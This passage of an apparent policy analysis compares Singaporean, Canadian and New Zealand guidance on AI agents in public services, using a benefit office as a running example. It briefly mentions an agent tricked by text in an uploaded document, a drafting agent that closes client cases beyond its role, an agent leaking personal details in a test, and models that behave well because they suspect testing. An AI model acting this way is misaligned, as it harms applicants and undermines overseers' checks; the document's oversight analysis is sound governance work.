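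By contrast, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told departments in January 2026 that "AI should not be regarded as a means to replace employees" and should free them for more complex work. This is guidance, and a department can still cut jobs for budgetary reasons and then find that AI is the only way to cope.

### Singapore's limits on agents

IMDA published version 1.0 of its framework for agents on 22 January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework starts from an agent's *action-space*, which is the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, and its *autonomy*, which is how freely it can choose among them. An agent that can only read claims has a small action-space, however well it reads them. One that can email applicants and change records has a large action-space, but a strict procedure can still keep its autonomy low.

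An organisation should assess the risk by considering these properties, the sensitivity of the data, the complexity of the task, and whether people can undo what the agent does. It should then limit what the agent can do before relying on anyone to supervise it. IMDA prefers limits built into the software to instructions in plain language. If the benefit office tells its agent never to send a refusal, the agent may still send one because it misreads its instructions or is tricked by text in an applicant's uploaded document. It cannot send one if it has no permission to send letters.

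The framework also recommends *checkpoints*, where the agent must stop and wait for a person, before high-stakes or irreversible actions and after unusual behaviour. IMDA counts sending a message as irreversible, so on a strict reading an official would have to approve every request for documents as well as every refusal. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 claims need a request for documents and 1,000 end in a draft refusal. Approving the requests at a minute each would take only about 67 hours, but an official who has approved 4,000 harmless emails may approve the refusals just as quickly. IMDA acknowledges that constant human oversight becomes impractical at scale.

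One of its case studies suggests a way round this. Dayos, a Singapore-based company, sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles the simplest 60%, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the riskiest 10%.

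The benefit office could let its agent send a standard request for a missing form, require approval for any refusal, and bar it from suspending existing payments. The comparison is limited, because an employee whose password reset fails can ask again in five minutes, while a family that misses a rent payment may not recover so easily.

Singapore's government has followed its own advice to move gradually, at least with software developers. In October 2025 GovTech gave its staff two coding assistants that can act as agents, and it added a third in April 2026. The first phase excluded critical systems and outside connections. Developers in other agencies will get the tools next, followed by contractors. During the first phase GovTech found that constant requests for approval wore people down, so it let agents run some commands without approval in a sealed-off environment. This experience is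 useful, but it is weak evidence of how officials would supervise an agent that handles benefit claims, because programmers can test code before using it and can usually reverse a bad change.

The framework is guidance for any organisation that deploys agents, and companies and ministries can ignore it without breaking any rule. IM8, the government's internal manual, may make some of the framework's recommendations compulsory for ministries, but outsiders cannot check. The government also encourages AI spending. Mayer Brown notes that for 2027 and 2028 companies will be able to deduct four times their qualifying AI spending from taxable income, up to S$50,000 a year.

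### Canada's guides and the directive's reach

Canada combines guidance with a binding rule. Its *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* tells federal institutions to explore the technology but use it only where they can manage the risks effectively. In May 2026 the government added the *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which has two principles specific to agents. *Bounded autonomy* means tight limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions, with a plain label such as "draft only". *Recoverability* means staff can pause the agent, undo what it did where possible, and consult a log that the agent cannot alter.

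Much of the Canadian guide's advice matches Singapore's, but it is more specific about who is responsible. It says every agent should have a named owner, and when that person leaves, the department should pause the agent unless somebody else formally takes it over. A person should confirm any action that sends, publishes, approves, spends or updates something, unless its impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse it. That exception would spare officials from approving thousands of harmless changes, though a department would have to decide whether it covers an email asking for payslips. The guide also tells managers to watch for staff who gradually start treating an agent's recommendations as decisions, and to have people occasionally do the agent's work by hand for comparison.

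Neither guide is binding, but the directive applies whenever an agent assists an administrative decision. The agentic guide includes a reminder to check this, with the example of an agent that reviews applications against eligibility rules and flags unclear files for officials, which is close to what the benefit office's agent does. The department would have to comply in full, or ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception to any requirement it could not meet, such as the right to test a supplier's model. Singapore's framework and New Zealand's charter have nothing as strong. The directive covers a Canadian department's agent even if it only drafts text, as long as the draft contains a recommendation.

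The gap is in actions that are not decisions. One of the guide's case studies imagines an agent that is supposed only to draft replies to clients during a surge of requests, but some of its replies trigger a setting that marks cases as resolved. Clients receive incomplete service and staff have to reopen the files. Nobody decided to refuse a client anything, so a department could believe that the directive did not apply. The guide recommends denying the agent permission to change a case's status, pausing it automatically if it tries, and having a tested way to reopen files. These measures would have prevented or contained the fault, but they are only advice.

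*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that technical controls can determine which resources an agent may reach without settling who is legally responsible for it or under what authority it acts. In the benefit office, the official who signs a refusal supplies the authority. If the agent sent refusals itself, the department would need a law that permits automated decisions, like the ones New Zealand passed for benefits and Canada has for immigration. The case is harder when an official signs 200 drafts in a morning, because a human has formally decided each one. A New Zealand department could therefore avoid the statutory safeguards for automated benefit decisions by keeping a reviewer who barely checks the drafts.

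### Who can test an agent

Official guidance on agents consistently recommends testing, the task small states have the least capacity for. Canada launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and Singapore has one at Nanyang Technological University. Both study the risks of advanced models and take part in joint exercises with foreign institutes, but neither approves the products that departments buy. In a 2025 exercise on agents, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led on cybersecurity. New Zealand has no equivalent institute.

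Institutes like these can examine whether a model leaks data or helps an attacker. They are less likely to know whether it applies a housing benefit rule correctly, because that depends on the benefits office's instructions, records and applicants. The most relevant public test so far comes from Singapore, where Google, GovTech, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency tested agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In one of three trials, the agent helped citizens apply for social assistance.

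The testers gave the agent both relevant information and personal details that it should have left out. In "a significant number of cases", according to IMDA, the agent included those details. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes classed them as relevant and sometimes treated everything it received as required. This finding is useful for a privacy assessment because a person applying for help with rent might disclose an illness unrelated to the claim. IMDA does not give the failure rate. The agent was working for the applicant, so the trial does not show how it would behave if it were judging the claim. One of the testers was a company that sells AI agents.

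Canada and New Zealand rely on larger partners for security. Their cyber agencies worked with Australian, British and American agencies on *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the guidance came out on 1 May and recommends adversarial testing, in which specialists try to make the agent misbehave. The guidance gives departments a good list of things to test, but a benefit office still has to find the specialists. Singapore's agencies can use GovTech's AI Guardian tools, though these mainly check what a chatbot writes. IMDA was still developing guidelines on testing agents when Singapore released its agentic AI framework, according to the digital ministry's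 launch notice, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

Finding rare failures takes large tests. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one claim in 1,000, a trial on 500 past claims has about a 60% chance of finding none. The office would need about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and it would have to repeat the trial after a major model update. A large welfare ministry has enough old files to run such a trial, and its officials already know the right answers. A small agency with a few hundred cases a year would depend on the supplier's results on tasks the supplier chose. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that recent models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence of good behaviour at work.

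### Safety cases or rules based on use

AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit, wants the directive to require more. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) proposes mandatory safety cases, continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and planning for bad scenarios, with nuclear power and aviation as models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The operator must make this argument before putting the system into use, and someone else must accept it.

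For the benefit office, one claim in a safety case might be that no family loses its benefit because of an agent's error that no official noticed. The evidence would include the agent's permissions, its results on 3,000 old benefit claims, and a test of how many planted errors the reviewers caught. If a department did not know how the model was trained, its safety case would be incomplete, whereas it would get a lower risk score on Canada's questionnaire.

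An aircraft maker knows its own design, has decades of accident data, and must convince a regulator that has its own engineers. By contrast, a benefit office rents a model it did not build, may have to replace its evidence after each upgrade, and has no regulator to convince. Without an independent reviewer, the department would write and approve its own safety case, as it now does with the shorter questionnaire. Requiring a safety case for every assistant would also give a small agency more paperwork than it could handle. A safety case makes more sense for level III and IV systems, and for agents that can take actions affecting people's money without human approval.

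Supporters of the existing approach can argue that rules based on use adapt well because they don't depend on the technology. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's list of covered activities already includes reviewing benefit applications and recommending approval or denial, so no new definition was needed when agents arrived. The EU's lawmakers, by contrast, had to add rules for general-purpose models to their AI statute while still negotiating it. A rule about the decision also protects an applicant in the same way whether a formula, a chatbot or an agent made the recommendation.

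That argument holds for the benefit agent but not for the assistant. A rule based on use depends on somebody declaring the use, and a department that gives Copilot to 5,000 staff cannot know how they all use it. In Canada's register, 86% of systems are for government staff, so the effect on the public often depends on what an official does with the output. The rule also misses harm from actions that are not decisions, like the closed cases in the Canadian guide. Continuous monitoring would help with both problems. An office could check a sample of the assistant's conversations for benefit claims, and review the agent's log for messages and changes that nobody approved. Staff might reasonably object to managers reading their prompts, so the sampling would need its own rules.

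Canada already has most of what it needs to govern agents. The directive classifies systems by their effect on people, and the agentic guide describes the permissions, logs and checkpoints that an agent needs. The Treasury Board could move the guide's main requirements into the directive for any agent at level II or above, and extend them to agents that can change a person's file without making a decision.
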